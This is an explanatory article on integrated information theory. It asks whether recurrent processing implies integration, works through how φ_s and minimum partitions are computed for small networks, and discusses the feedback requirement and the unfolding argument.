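# Does recurrent processing imply integration in integrated information theory?

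## What do recurrence and integration mean here?

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004. The theory identifies consciousness with a form of causal organisation. It holds that a physical system is conscious only if it has causal power over itself as one whole, so that dividing it into separate parts would destroy some of that power. IIT includes a mathematical procedure for deciding whether a system meets this condition, but people often use a rule of thumb about wiring instead. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) states the rule for both IIT and recurrent processing theory (RPT): "feedforward systems are never conscious, and feedback systems always are". In a feedforward system, influence runs only from input to output, so no unit's activity ever comes back to affect that unit. A feedback, or recurrent, system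 contains at least one path that leads from a unit back to itself.

In the body of their paper, Doerig and colleagues go further and write that integrated information is always above zero in recurrent systems. They mention this without defending it, while arguing that experiments cannot test theories of this sort. The summary in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* contains a weaker claim, that only architectures with feedback loops can realise consciousness. This allows for a system with many feedback loops that is not conscious.

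The neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed recurrent processing theory (RPT). In Doerig and colleagues' summary of the theory, the first forward sweep of activity through the visual system is unconscious, and consciousness begins when higher areas send signals back to the neurons that the sweep activated. They summarise the theory as saying that such recurrent processing is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

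### Five senses of "recurrent"

The word "recurrent" covers several properties, and a system can have some of them without the others. Three are properties of a wiring diagram, in which each unit is a dot and each direct causal influence is an arrow:

- at least one loop exists somewhere in the diagram;
- every unit lies on some loop;
- the diagram is strongly connected, which means that a path along the arrows leads from every unit to every other unit.

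Three networks of four units, A to D, show how these differ. In the first, A and B act on each other, C and D act on each other, and there are no connections between the pairs. Every unit is on a loop, but neither pair can affect the other. The second network adds a connection from B to C. It would count as one network if we ignored the direction of the connections, but influence passes only from the first pair to the second. In the third network, A acts on B, B on C, C on D and D on A, so there is a path from every unit to every other.

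| Drawing | At least one loop | Every unit on a loop | Strongly connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loop with a tail (A⇄B→C→D) | yes | no | no |
| Two separate loops (A⇄B, C⇄D) | yes | yes | no |
| Two loops joined one way (A⇄B→C⇄D) | yes | yes | no |
| One ring (A→B→C→D→A) | yes | yes | yes |

A system is strongly connected exactly when, however its units are divided into two groups, arrows cross the division in both directions. This equivalent definition is more relevant to IIT. Suppose that some unit X has no path to some unit Y. The group made up of X and every unit it can reach excludes Y, and no arrow leaves the group, because the arrow's target would also be reachable from X. So whenever a path is missing, there is a group of units that sends nothing to the rest. In the two loops joined one way, that group is C and D. Strong connectivity doesn't depend on how strong the arrows are,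 so two tightly coupled pairs with a very faint arrow in each direction between them are strongly connected, just as the ring is.

In the fourth sense, a network is recurrent only while signals are travelling back through it during a task. Return connections may exist but carry nothing at a given moment. RPT uses "recurrent" in this sense, since the visual system's wiring is the same during the first forward sweep as it is a moment later.

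In the fifth sense, recurrence is a property of programs. A program that takes its last output as its next input has a loop in its procedure, and one can describe that loop completely without knowing which physical parts of the machine act on which. IIT evaluates the physical parts, so whether a system counts as recurrent can depend on whether this sense or another is used, as the small coin counters described below show.

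### What IIT asks of a system

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) list properties that they take every conceivable experience to have, then look for a physical counterpart to each. Among these properties are that an experience exists, that it exists for the one who has it, and that it is unitary. A person facing a white wall does not have one experience of its left side and another of its right. The physical counterpart of existence is causal power, the ability to "take and make a difference". Existence for oneself corresponds to causal power over oneself, and unity to the requirement that this power belong to the set of units as a whole. They call the step from experience to physics an inference to a good explanation, so it is not a proof. A reader may reject it, but what the theory implies about feedback stays the same.

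A digital camera's light sensors do not meet the requirement that a system have causal power over itself. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the sensors record a picture of a cue ball, which gives information to anyone who looks at it. But the sensors do not act on one another, so as a system they have no integrated information, however many there are.

To apply IIT, an investigator first lists the system's units, which might be neurons, logic gates or anything else that can be observed and manipulated. Each unit has a small number of states, such as on and off, and the state of the system is the list of its units' states, so three on/off units have eight joint states. The investigator then finds the transition probabilities, which give the probability of each possible next state for every state the system can be set to. For three on/off units, these fill a table of eight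 rows and eight columns. IIT assumes that the table is complete and that, given the present state, the units' next states are independent of one another.

The investigator has to set the states by intervention, because watching the system run may not reveal its causal structure. The preprint *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026) gives an example with three on/off units. Each unit copies the previous state of one source unit with probability 0.75 and takes the opposite state otherwise. In one network the units form a ring, in which A acts on B, B on C and C on A. In the other, A and B copy each other, and C copies itself. If all three units are on, every unit has a source that is on and so stays on with probability 0.75. All three stay on with probability about 0.42 in both networks, and the other seven possible next states also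 have matching probabilities. Somebody who saw only what follows this one state could not tell the networks apart. But if the investigator sets C on and the other two off, the most likely next state has only A on in the ring and only C on in the other network.

IIT's test for unity uses this table. The test is to cut the system into parts, replace the influences that cross the cut with noise, and measure how much less the system determines its own past and future. The minimum partition is the cut with the smallest loss relative to the largest loss possible across that cut. The loss across the minimum partition is the system integrated information, φ_s, measured in ibits. An ibit is an information value in bits weighted by a probability. If φ_s is zero, some cut makes no difference to the system as a whole, so the system is reducible.

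The cuts are directional, so a cut can remove only a part's inputs or only its outputs. This is because *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023), which introduced this version of the measure, requires every part of a system both to affect the rest and to be affected by it. On this view, a group of units that only affects the rest, or is only affected by it, is not part of the system. The theory therefore requires strong connectivity, and Albantakis and colleagues state that φ_s is zero for any system that lacks it.

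Accordingly, with all units on, Tanabe's ring has a φ_s of about 0.494 ibits. Tanabe's other network, a pair with a separate self-copying unit, has a φ_s of zero as a three-unit system, although every unit lies on a loop. Parts of that system are still integrated. The pair, A and B, has a φ_s of about 0.658 ibits when tested alone, more than the ring. C alone also has a positive φ_s, since Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026), in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, count a single unit as a whole by definition. Their formula gives about 0.415 ibits for a unit that keeps its state with probability 0.75.

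φ_s always belongs to a particular candidate system, a set of units tested with all other units treated as background. When candidates overlap, IIT's exclusion rule counts only the one with the highest φ_s. That set is a complex, and in IIT only a complex is a substrate of consciousness. In a three-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analyse, the whole network has a φ_s of 0.13 ibits, a pair inside it has 0.17, and one member of that pair has 0.04 alone. The pair is the complex, so according to IIT the network is not conscious as a whole, even though its φ_s is above zero and it is therefore integrated. A system can fail to be one conscious entity either because its φ_s is zero or because an overlapping set has a higher φ_s.

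### Activity and procedure under IIT's test

Transition probabilities cover every state the system could be set to, so a unit can contribute without being active. Albantakis and colleagues show this with a network of five units that forms a single complex, with a φ_s of 1.1 ibits. When they switch one unit from on to off, the complex still contains all five units and φ_s changes only slightly. When they instead fix that unit in the off state, so that no intervention could turn it on, the complex shrinks to the other four. A working but silent return connection therefore counts as feedback in IIT, whereas in RPT feedback that carries no signal does nothing. The current state still matters in IIT, because φ_s is computed for one state at a time and can differ between states.

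A program can be recurrent, in the sense that it loops, whether or not the physical units running it form one system. Albantakis and colleagues compare three coin counters, each built from three on/off units, that open a gate after eight coins. All three run the same loop, cycling through eight internal states and computing each state from the last one and the input. Their internal wiring differs, and in the third device unit A sends to B and C but receives nothing back from them. The first two devices are each a complex with a φ_s of 2 ibits. The third has a φ_s of zero, and its units form three separate complexes of one unit each.

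The figure of 2 ibits comes from the 2023 measure. In April 2026, Mayner and colleagues revised the measure to require that a system also leave itself alternative states. A system whose next state is certain has no alternatives, so it now gets a φ_s of zero, whatever its wiring. The counters are deterministic, so the first two would also score zero, and the contrast between the three holds only under the 2023 measure. Tanabe's figures already use the revised measure, and the contrast between his two networks remains because his units are noisy.

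### φ_s and Φ

Older papers often use a single phi, whatever the typeface, for two different quantities. Doerig and colleagues, for example, treat a system as conscious if its ϕ is above zero and also say that its degree of consciousness rises with ϕ. IIT 4.0 has a separate symbol for each quantity. Small φ_s determines whether a set of units is one system, and comparing its value across overlapping sets shows where that system's borders lie. Once a complex has been identified this way, capital Φ, or structure integrated information, measures how much causal structure it specifies. In IIT, this amount is the quantity of consciousness.

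Computing Φ starts with finding the subsets of units inside the complex that have their own irreducible cause and irreducible effect within it, which IIT calls distinctions. Several distinctions form a relation when their causes or effects concern the same units in the same states. Each distinction and relation has its own integrated information value, and Φ is the sum of these values, not the result of a single cut of the whole system.

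φ_s and Φ can differ widely, so a low Φ does not show that a system is divided. Albantakis and colleagues report a φ_s of 1.74 ibits and a Φ of only 7.65 for a ring of six noisy copying units, because single units are the only subsets in a ring that form distinctions. A more densely connected lattice, also of six units, has a Φ of 11,452. The two integrated coin counters have the same φ_s, 2 ibits, but Φ values of 21.01 and 3.64.

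The 2026 revision also changes the scale of φ_s for nearly deterministic systems. The units of the six-unit ring copy so reliably that the ring specifies its next state with a probability of about 0.90. The revised rule caps φ_s at the negative logarithm of that probability, which lowers the ring's φ_s from 1.74 to about 0.16 ibits. The ring is still integrated, but φ_s values from 2023 and 2026 are not directly comparable.

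All of these values describe small model networks. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, point out that nobody has computed Φ for a real physical system, and they argue that it is not well defined for one. They also warn against confusing the structure that Φ sums up with the physical wiring, since IIT derives that structure from probabilities of past and future states. A wiring diagram can show that a path is missing, but it is not enough to calculate φ_s or Φ.

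The sentence from *The Unfolding Argument* combines two separate claims about φ_s. The first is that integration requires feedback, so a system without any path back has a φ_s of zero. The second is that feedback is sufficient for integration, which may depend on what "feedback" means. If it means only that every unit lies on a loop, Tanabe's pair with its self-copying neighbour is a counterexample. Strongly connected networks are the harder case, because every unit can reach every other, so any failure of integration must have a cause other than a missing path.

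## How is the minimum partition of a small system computed?

Computing φ_s requires only the table of transition probabilities and the current state. Albantakis and colleagues set out the steps, and a two-unit system is small enough to work through by hand. The example here is the pair from Tanabe's networks, A and B, which copy each other with a probability, or reliability, of 0.75 and are both on.

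### The background units

IIT does not count what the background units do as the candidate system's own causal power, so the investigator turns the full table into two tables that cover only the candidate's units, one for effects and one for causes.

In the effect table, the background units stay in their current state, w. The probability that the system goes from its current state s to a next state y is then

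p(y | s) = p(y | s, w)

where the right-hand side comes from the full table. This step can remove an influence that exists in the wiring. Suppose that A turns on only if B and an outside unit X were both on. If X is off now, A will be off next whatever B does, so the effect table shows no influence of B on A.

The cause table describes how the system came to be in s, which also depends on the earlier state of the background. Nobody knows that state, so IIT works with probabilities. It treats all earlier states of the whole network as equally likely and uses the network's current state u to find P(v | u), the probability that the background was in state v. The probability that an earlier system state x led to s is then

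p(s | x) = ∏ᵢ Σᵥ p(sᵢ | x, v) × P(v | u)

where sᵢ is the current state of unit i. The formula averages over the background separately for each unit and then multiplies the results. A single average for the whole system would leave the units correlated through the background they share, and the system would get credit for that correlation.

In February 2023, Marshall and colleagues still held the background in its current state for both causes and effects. Albantakis and colleagues changed this eight months later, and they list the treatment of the background among the choices still open. The copying pair has no background, so both of its tables are the same as its full table.

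### The cause and effect that the system specifies

Next, IIT selects one effect state and one cause state, and the later steps measure only what happens to these. For each state y that could follow, the intrinsic effect information is

ii_e(y) = p(y | s) × log₂( p(y | s) / q(y) )

Here q(y) is the chance probability of y, its average probability over all the states the system could start from. The logarithm, called informativeness, is the number of bits by which the current state raises the probability of y above chance. It is negative if the current state makes y less likely. The factor in front of the logarithm, called selectivity, lowers ii_e when the next state is uncertain. The state with the highest ii_e is the effect the system specifies, written y′ below. If every state has exactly its chance probability, the system has no causal power over itself, and there is nothing to cut.

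In the pair, each unit stays on with probability 0.75, so both stay on with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. Each of the four joint states has a chance probability of 0.25. The ii_e of "both on" is therefore 0.5625 × log₂(2.25), or 0.658 ibits. The other three states are less likely than chance and have negative values, so the pair specifies "both on" as its effect.

The formula for a possible cause x contains a probability in each direction of time:

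ii_c(x) = b(x | s) × log₂( p(s | x) / q(s) )

The logarithm compares the probability that x leads to s with the chance probability of s. The selectivity b(x | s) is the probability that the system was in x, given that it is in s now. By Bayes' rule, this is p(s | x) divided by its sum over all earlier states x. For the pair, b is again 0.5625 for "both on", so "both on" is also the specified cause and ii_c is also 0.658.

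The cause and effect values, ii_c and ii_e, can differ. Marshall and colleagues describe four deterministic units, A to D, in which every joint state has exactly one predecessor and one successor. The next state is certain, compared with a probability of 1/16 by chance, so ii_e is log₂(16), or 4, and ii_c is also 4. They then give D the same rule as A. The two units now always agree after a step, so only eight next states are possible and ii_e falls to 3. Two earlier states could have produced the current one, so each has a selectivity of one half and ii_c falls to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

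The specified states may differ from the system's actual previous and next states. Outside influences also affect what the system does, but this step covers only what the system determines about itself.

### The directional partitions

A directional partition divides the units into two or more parts and, for each part, cuts its inputs from the rest of the system, its outputs to the rest, or both. A connection between two parts survives only if the sending part keeps its outputs and the receiving part keeps its inputs. Connections inside a part always survive.

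In IIT's notation, X is the set of units whose outputs to a given part are removed by the partition. If the part loses its inputs, X contains every unit outside the part. If the part loses only its outputs, X contains only the outside units that also lose their outputs.

The pair can be divided in only one way, into A and B. Each unit can have any of the three labels, which makes nine labelled partitions. Seven of these remove both connections, one removes only the connection from A to B, and one removes only the connection from B to A, so there are three different cuts to test. Tanabe counted 22 different cuts for three units and 510,313 for eight.

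### Noise in place of the cut inputs

To compute the effect of a cut, IIT replaces each removed input with noise. It takes the probability of a unit's next state and averages it over all the states that the cut inputs could have, giving each the same weight. The surviving inputs keep their actual current states:

p_θ(yⱼ | s) = the average of p(yⱼ | z, r) over all states z of the units in X

Here θ is the partition, yⱼ is the next state of unit j, and r is the current state of the units that still reach it. Multiplying the probabilities for all units gives p_θ(y | s), the probability of the system's next state after the cut. Each receiving unit gets independent noise, even if two units have lost input from the same source.

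Switching the input off would not have the same effect, because "off" is a state like any other and would still carry information to the receiving unit. The calculation averages probabilities already in the table, so nobody has to inject noise into a real device.

In the pair, B is on at the next step with probability 0.75 if A was on and 0.25 if A was off. If the connection from A to B is cut, B is on with the average of these probabilities, 0.5. A still stays on with probability 0.75, so both units stay on with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. If both connections are cut, that probability falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is chance level.

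The loss on the effect side, called the integrated effect information, is

φ_e(θ) = p(y′ | s) × log₂( p(y′ | s) / p_θ(y′ | s) )

This has the same form as ii_e, but it compares the intact system with the cut system instead of with chance. The loss on the cause side, for the specified cause x′, is

φ_c(θ) = b(x′ | s) × log₂( p(s | x′) / p_θ(s | x′) )

A cut sometimes makes the specified state more likely. The logarithm is then negative, and IIT counts the loss as zero. The loss for the whole partition is the smaller of the two values:

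φ_s(θ) = min( φ_c(θ), φ_e(θ) )

IIT takes the smaller of the cause and effect values because it requires a system both to have a cause within itself and to produce an effect within itself. A system that is reducible on either side therefore counts as reducible.

| Connections removed | A stays on | B stays on | Both stay on | Loss (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | – |
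| A→B | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.329 |
| B→A | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.329 |
| both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.658 |

The table shows the losses on the effect side. The losses on the cause side are the same, because their formula uses the same probabilities.

### Dividing by the size of the cut

IIT does not simply choose the cut with the smallest loss. It first divides each loss by the number of possible connections that the cut affects:

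N(θ) = the sum, over all parts, of (units in the part) × (units in X for that part)

The count N(θ) includes connections that could exist between these units but do not. The minimum partition θ′ is the partition with the lowest ratio of φ_s(θ) to N(θ). The system's φ_s is the loss for that partition, φ_s(θ′), not divided by N(θ′).

Marshall and colleagues prove that N(θ) is also the largest loss that any system of on/off units could have across the cut. The loss is greatest when the specified state is certain, which makes the selectivity 1. Cutting m of a unit's inputs replaces its intact probability with an average over the 2ᵐ possible states of those inputs. One of those is the state the inputs are actually in, so the average is at least the intact probability divided by 2ᵐ. The unit can therefore lose at most m bits, one for each cut input. Adding these maximum losses across units gives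 N(θ).

The ratio is therefore the share of the possible loss that actually occurs. Without the division, the search would be biased against large cuts, because they can cause a larger loss. In a system of six units, a cut that separates one unit from the rest in both directions affects 10 possible connections, while a cut into two halves affects 18. Albantakis and colleagues describe a system of two large groups joined through a few interconnected units. The system is weakest between the groups, but a search for the smallest loss without the division could split off a single unit instead. Dividing by the possible loss lets the search find the cut between the groups.

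The division can change which cut is the minimum partition, even in a very small system. In Tanabe's ring of three units, with a reliability of 0.75 and all units on, the loss from a cut is 0.247 ibits for every connection it removes. The table lists the cut with the lowest ratio for each number of connections removed.

| Ring connections removed | Possible connections affected | Loss (ibits) | Ratio |
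|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.247 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.494 | 0.099 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.740 | 0.123 |

The cut with the lowest ratio removes two of the ring's three connections, so the ring's φ_s is 0.494. Tanabe proves that in every ring of three or more such units, the minimum partition removes exactly two connections.

The name "minimum partition" is a little misleading, because another cut of the same ring gives only half as much integrated information. This seems to conflict with the principle that Marshall and colleagues use to justify the search, which is that a system cannot exist as one system more than it does across its weakest link. They define the weakest link as the one with the weakest interactions relative to the number and size of the parts. This definition is reasonable, but others are possible, and the size of φ_s depends on which one is chosen.

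The division does not affect whether φ_s is zero. A cut with no loss has a ratio of zero, which is the lowest possible ratio. So if any such cut exists, one of them is the minimum partition with or without the division.

### Ties

The pair's three cuts all have a ratio of 0.329. Removing one connection gives a loss of 0.329 and affects one possible connection, while removing both gives a loss of 0.658 and affects two. When partitions tie, the minimum partition is the one with the largest loss before division. Albantakis and colleagues base this rule on their principle of maximal existence, that "what exists is what exists the most". The pair's minimum partition is therefore the cut that removes both connections, and φ_s is 0.658 ibits. They apply the same principle when two cause or effect states tie for the highest intrinsic information, choosing the state with the larger integrated information.

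The tie rule doubles the pair's φ_s only because the two connections are exactly equal. If B copies A with probability 0.76 instead of 0.75, while A is unchanged, the same formulas give a loss of 0.333 for cutting A's input, 0.344 for cutting B's input and 0.678 for cutting both. Half of 0.678 is 0.339, so cutting A's input alone now gives the lowest ratio, and φ_s falls by almost half, to 0.333.

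A value such as 0.658 is therefore exact for a perfectly symmetric model but a poor guide to a similar system whose connections differ slightly. The jump also matters when someone compares φ_s values to decide which of several overlapping sets is the complex. It doesn't affect whether the pair is reducible, because every cut causes a loss in both versions. Albantakis and colleagues say that how to resolve ties and how to treat the background are among the choices that need further evaluation.

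### The cap from *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*

Mayner and colleagues revised the measure in a preprint posted in October 2025 and published in the journal *Entropy* in 2026. The revision keeps the steps described so far and adds a cap at the end.

Mayner and colleagues base their argument on what a system can do without an experimenter. Consider a single unit that always keeps its state. An experimenter can set it on and then off, and so find out that its state makes a difference to what follows. But if the unit is on and nobody interferes, it can only stay on. It has no alternative states of its own, so they conclude that it can't make a difference to itself.

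They therefore require two things of a system. It must raise the probability of a specific state, which they call specification. It must also leave itself alternatives to that state, which they call differentiation. On the effect side, the formulas are

specification = p(y′ | s) × log₂( p(y′ | s) / q(y′) )

differentiation = –log₂ p(y′ | s)

Specification is the old ii_e under a new name. Differentiation is zero when the specified state is certain and grows as that state becomes less likely. On the cause side, specification is the old ii_c, and differentiation is –log₂ b(x′ | s). The intrinsic information of the system, ii, is now the smallest of these four values, and φ_s can't exceed it:

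φ_s = min( φ_c(θ′), φ_e(θ′), ii )

For a single unit, which has no parts to separate, φ_s is simply ii.

In the pair, differentiation is –log₂(0.5625), or 0.830 ibits, on both sides. Specification is 0.658 on both sides, so the cap is 0.658. This equals the loss across the minimum partition because removing both connections leaves the units at chance, and specification is also measured against chance. The revision therefore leaves the pair's φ_s at 0.658.

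It does change the value for more reliable pairs. Under Tanabe's formula, φ_s now peaks at about 0.747 ibits, at a reliability of about 0.772, and falls after that. At a reliability of 0.9, the loss across the minimum partition is 1.374 ibits, but differentiation is only 0.304, so φ_s is 0.304. At a reliability of 1, differentiation is zero, so φ_s is zero too, as it is for every deterministic loop.

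Mayner and colleagues also recomputed φ_s for the six-unit lattice that Albantakis and colleagues analysed in 2023. A parameter K controls how deterministic the lattice's units are. Differentiation limits φ_s when K is above about 2.839, and the 2023 analysis used K = 4, so the revised φ_s is lower. All six units still form the complex at that value of K.

### Having a minimum partition is not the same as being divided

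Every system of two or more units has a minimum partition, because some cut always has the lowest ratio. A dashed line through a network diagram marks where the system is weakest and doesn't by itself show that the network falls into two systems. The system is reducible by partition only if the loss at that cut is zero.

Marshall and colleagues computed the minimum partitions of three four-unit networks with different connection strengths, using the 2023 measure. They also compared each network's φ_s with its intrinsic information. This comparison shows how much of the network's causal power depends on the connections across the cut.

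| Network | What the minimum partition cuts | φ_s (ibits) | Share of intrinsic information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric cycle | both directions between two neighbouring pairs | 0.339 | 48.1% |
| Three strongly linked units and a weakly linked fourth | outputs of the fourth unit | 0.063 | 10.0% |
| Two strongly linked pairs with weak links between them | both directions between the pairs | 0.148 | 21.2% |

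The symmetric cycle has no fault line, but it has two equivalent minimum partitions because its four units form neighbouring pairs in two ways. The other two networks have fault lines, and their minimum partitions follow them. A fault line lowers φ_s but does not by itself make a system reducible. All three networks have a φ_s above zero, so none is reducible.

A system fails to count as integrated only if its φ_s is exactly zero. If A still copies B with probability 0.75 but B copies A with probability only 0.501, B's input is almost pure noise. Cutting that input loses about 0.001 ibits, which is the pair's φ_s, so the pair still counts as integrated. A cut makes φ_s zero only if it leaves the probability of the specified state unchanged, or raises it, on either the cause or the effect side.

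Under the revised measure, a φ_s of zero no longer guarantees that some cut causes no loss. The cap can also reduce φ_s to zero, even if every cut makes a difference.

### How the definition of the partition has changed

Integrated information theory has always involved finding a system's weakest cut, but the definition of that cut has changed several times. In *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), Tononi considered only divisions into two parts. He let the outputs of one part take every possible state with equal probability, measured how much information this sent to the other part, then repeated this in the opposite direction and added the two amounts. The minimum partition was the division with the lowest sum relative to the information capacity of the smaller part. Φ was the sum for that division, without this adjustment for capacity, and did not depend on the system's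 current state.

In *Integrated information in discrete dynamical systems* (2008), Balduzzi and Tononi made the measure depend on the system's current state. They compared what the whole system's current state implies about its previous state with what the parts imply separately, and they allowed partitions into more than two parts. This version measured only causes.

Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi published IIT 3.0 in 2014. This version added effects and made the cut one-way, from one part to another. They compared the full set of causes and effects that the system's subsets specify before and after the cut, instead of one probability for the whole system, and did not divide the result by the size of the cut. IIT 4.0 separated φ_s from Φ, restored that division and allowed any number of parts, each with its own direction.

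The change in 2014 to one-way cuts had the largest effect on the question of feedback. Take two units in which B copies A perfectly and A receives nothing from B. The 2004 measure gives 1 bit from A to B and nothing from B to A, so Φ is 1. The 2008 measure also gives 1 bit, because B's state implies what A's state was, and neither unit taken separately implies anything about the past. Both versions therefore count a purely feedforward pair as integrated. With a one-way cut, the investigator can remove B's influence on A while leaving A's influence on B intact. Since B has no influence on A, the cut removes nothing and the value is zero.

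## Does integration require feedback, and is that requirement defensible?

A feedforward pair has a φ_s of zero because one of its possible cuts, from the second unit to the first, changes nothing. For the same reason, φ_s is zero for every system that is not strongly connected, regardless of its size or how many loops it contains.

### The proof

If a candidate system is not strongly connected, it contains a group of units, R, that sends nothing to the rest. A partition that cuts the outputs of R and the inputs of the remaining units can remove only connections from R to the rest, so in this system it removes nothing.

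1. The next state of a unit outside R does not depend on R, so replacing R's signals with noise leaves that unit's probabilities unchanged.
2. Units inside R keep all their inputs, so their probabilities do not change either.
3. The specified effect state is therefore as likely after the cut as before, so the loss is zero.
4. Because a cut with no loss always has the lowest ratio, φ_s is zero.

The 2026 cap can only lower φ_s, so the result holds under both versions of the measure.

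For example, suppose A and B are both on. A keeps its own state with probability 0.75, and B copies A with probability 0.75. B sends nothing to A.

| Connections cut | Both stay on | Loss on the effect side (ibits) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5625 | – |
| A→B | 0.375 | 0.329 |
| B→A | 0.5625 | 0 |
| both | 0.375 | 0.329 |

If IIT allowed only two-way cuts, this pair would count as integrated, even though the cut would make a difference only by removing A's effect on B. Marshall and colleagues use the same kind of case to explain why they need directional cuts.

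Single units need feedback too. If a unit has no connection to itself, its next state doesn't depend on its present one, so it specifies nothing about itself and has a φ_s of zero. A network without loops therefore contains no complex of any size. A self-connection is enough to raise a unit's φ_s above zero, as in Tanabe's self-copying unit.

The feedback path has to run inside the candidate system. In a ring of three units, A can affect B directly, but B can affect A only through C. If an investigator tests A and B alone, C is part of the background and φ_s is zero. Likewise, if a device's outputs affect its inputs only through the outside world, that loop doesn't count toward the device's integration.

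Tanabe checked the rule by computer in networks where every unit has exactly one input and one output. Every unit in such a network lies on a loop, but the network is strongly connected only if all the units form a single ring. Of the six possible networks of three units, the two rings had a positive φ_s and the other four had zero. A random network of this kind with n units has a 1/n chance of being a single ring, so 90% of ten-unit networks have a φ_s of zero as a whole.

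### A feedforward network with positive φ

The 2008 measure can also count feedforward networks larger than a pair as integrated. Balduzzi and Tononi computed φ for a strictly feedforward, tree-shaped network with a single unit at the top. φ was 0.3 bits when no unit was firing and 1 bit when all of them were. The minimum partition separated the top unit from its inputs. Enlarging the tree made no significant difference to φ as long as this bottleneck remained, but in a grid-shaped feedforward network, φ grew with size. Balduzzi and Tononi concluded that feedforward networks can reach high values of φ, but inefficiently.

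The tree has a positive φ for the same reason the pair does. The state of the top unit carries information about the earlier states of the units below it, and separating the top unit from those below destroys this information. The 2008 measure was zero only for systems that could be decomposed into independent parts, so it was positive for the tree.

Balduzzi and Tononi did exclude some units that only receive signals. They attached three copying units to a three-unit complex and found that φ for all six was zero, because the copies added no information. They compared the copies to the light sensors in a camera. But a receiving unit could be included if it added information. Giving the tree a second top unit lowered φ from 0.3 bits to zero if the unit did the same job as the first, but raised it to 0.5 bits if the unit extracted different information. With one-way cuts, all these units fall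 outside the system, whether or not they add information.

Marshall and colleagues derive the stricter test by combining two of IIT's requirements, existence and unity. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, object that one-way partitions simply enforce the assumption that consciousness requires feedback. They are right that the proof does not independently support this assumption, because it shows only that the requirement follows from the choice of cuts.

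There is some reason to require feedback. A network with L layers and no loops retains nothing of its present state after L steps, and its activity then depends only on its inputs and chance. This fits poorly with the idea of a system that exists for itself. However, φ_s is measured over a single step, and over that step the tree does constrain its own state. Doerig and colleagues also cite work by Barrett and Mediano and by Bayne for the claim that IIT's axioms don't determine ϕ uniquely. Someone can therefore agree that every experience is unitary and still prefer the 2008 test.

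### Measures computed from recordings

Nobody can set a brain to each of its possible states, so researchers have also developed measures of integration that use recorded activity. Doerig and colleagues write that empirical measures of ϕ give very different results, citing a comparison by Mediano, Seth and Barrett.

Such a measure can be positive without feedback. For example, we can take the information that a system's past gives about its present and subtract the information that each part's past gives about that part's own present. If A is on or off at random at each step and B copies A's previous state, the whole gives 1 bit and the parts give zero, as under the 2008 measure. The difference is therefore 1 bit, even though B never influences A.

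The measure can be positive even when the two recorded units are not connected. If a hidden unit sends the same random signal to B and, one step later, to C, then C appears to copy B and the measure is again 1 bit. A positive value from a recording is therefore weak evidence of feedback unless the researcher tests each direction separately and can rule out shared causes.

Balduzzi and Tononi describe two four-unit systems that produce identical recordings, so any measure based only on recordings gives both the same value, even though their φ differs. Both systems count in binary from 0 to 15 and then start again. In the first, the units interact, and φ is 4 or 0.19 bits, depending on the state. In the second, each unit plays back its own list of states without influence from the others, and φ is zero.

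### The unfolding argument

If consciousness requires feedback, two devices could respond identically to every input while only one was conscious. The unfolding argument of Doerig and colleagues starts from this consequence.

Unfolding means replacing a recurrent network with a feedforward one that does the same job. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) gives a small example with two units, x and y, and an input u. At each step, x takes y's previous value, and y turns on if exactly one of x and u was on. If both units start off, then after three inputs y is on exactly when only one of the first and third inputs was on. To unfold the network, a designer builds a new x and y for each step, connecting each pair only to the next. After three inputs, these six units, each used once, give the same answer as the original two.

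The method also works for noisy networks, which matters because the 2026 measure gives deterministic systems a φ_s of zero. If every copy of a unit has its own source of noise, the unfolded network produces each possible output with the same probability as the original.

Doerig and colleagues rely on a more general result. Both recurrent and feedforward networks can approximate any input-output function to any desired accuracy. Their argument has four premises:

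1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which in turn rely on people's reports of what they experience.
2. For every recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function, and the reverse is also true.
3. If two systems have the same input-output function, no experiment based on physical measurement can tell them apart, unless it measures their brain activity or other internal workings.
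4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the physical basis of consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

"The Unfolding Argument" concludes that theories such as IIT and recurrent processing theory (RPT) are either false or outside science. It argues that such a theory is false if it accepts that a feedforward network with the same input-output behavior as a recurrent one can be conscious, and outside science if it denies this, because no experiment can support the denial.

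The second premise covers more than ordinary behaviour, because Doerig and colleagues count stimulation of the brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses as another input. They also imagine a surgeon replacing the brain's recurrent sound-processing areas with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient would describe music and rain exactly as before, so nobody could tell from the patient's reports that anything had changed. They cite feedforward and recurrent networks that both play Atari video games at a superhuman level as a real example of different wiring achieving similar results.

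Doerig and colleagues also argue in the other direction. They insert a device with high ϕ into a feedforward network, then add feedforward units that undo the device's effect on the signal. The network behaves as before but has high ϕ. By choosing a different device, they could in principle build a system that reports seeing a cat but, according to IIT, experiences the smell of ham. The 2026 revision complicates this construction, because the device must now be noisy and later units can't exactly undo random changes. A designer can avoid the problem by attaching a noisy recurrent network that receives signals but sends none back. This leaves behaviour unchanged and still adds a complex.

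### Matched systems

An unfolded network is usually much larger than the original, so a defender of IIT might say that feedback matters because it makes a system efficient. Hanson and Walker tested this by looking for pairs of networks with the same number of units and the same transitions between states. They used the 2014 version of Φ, which had the role φ_s has now.

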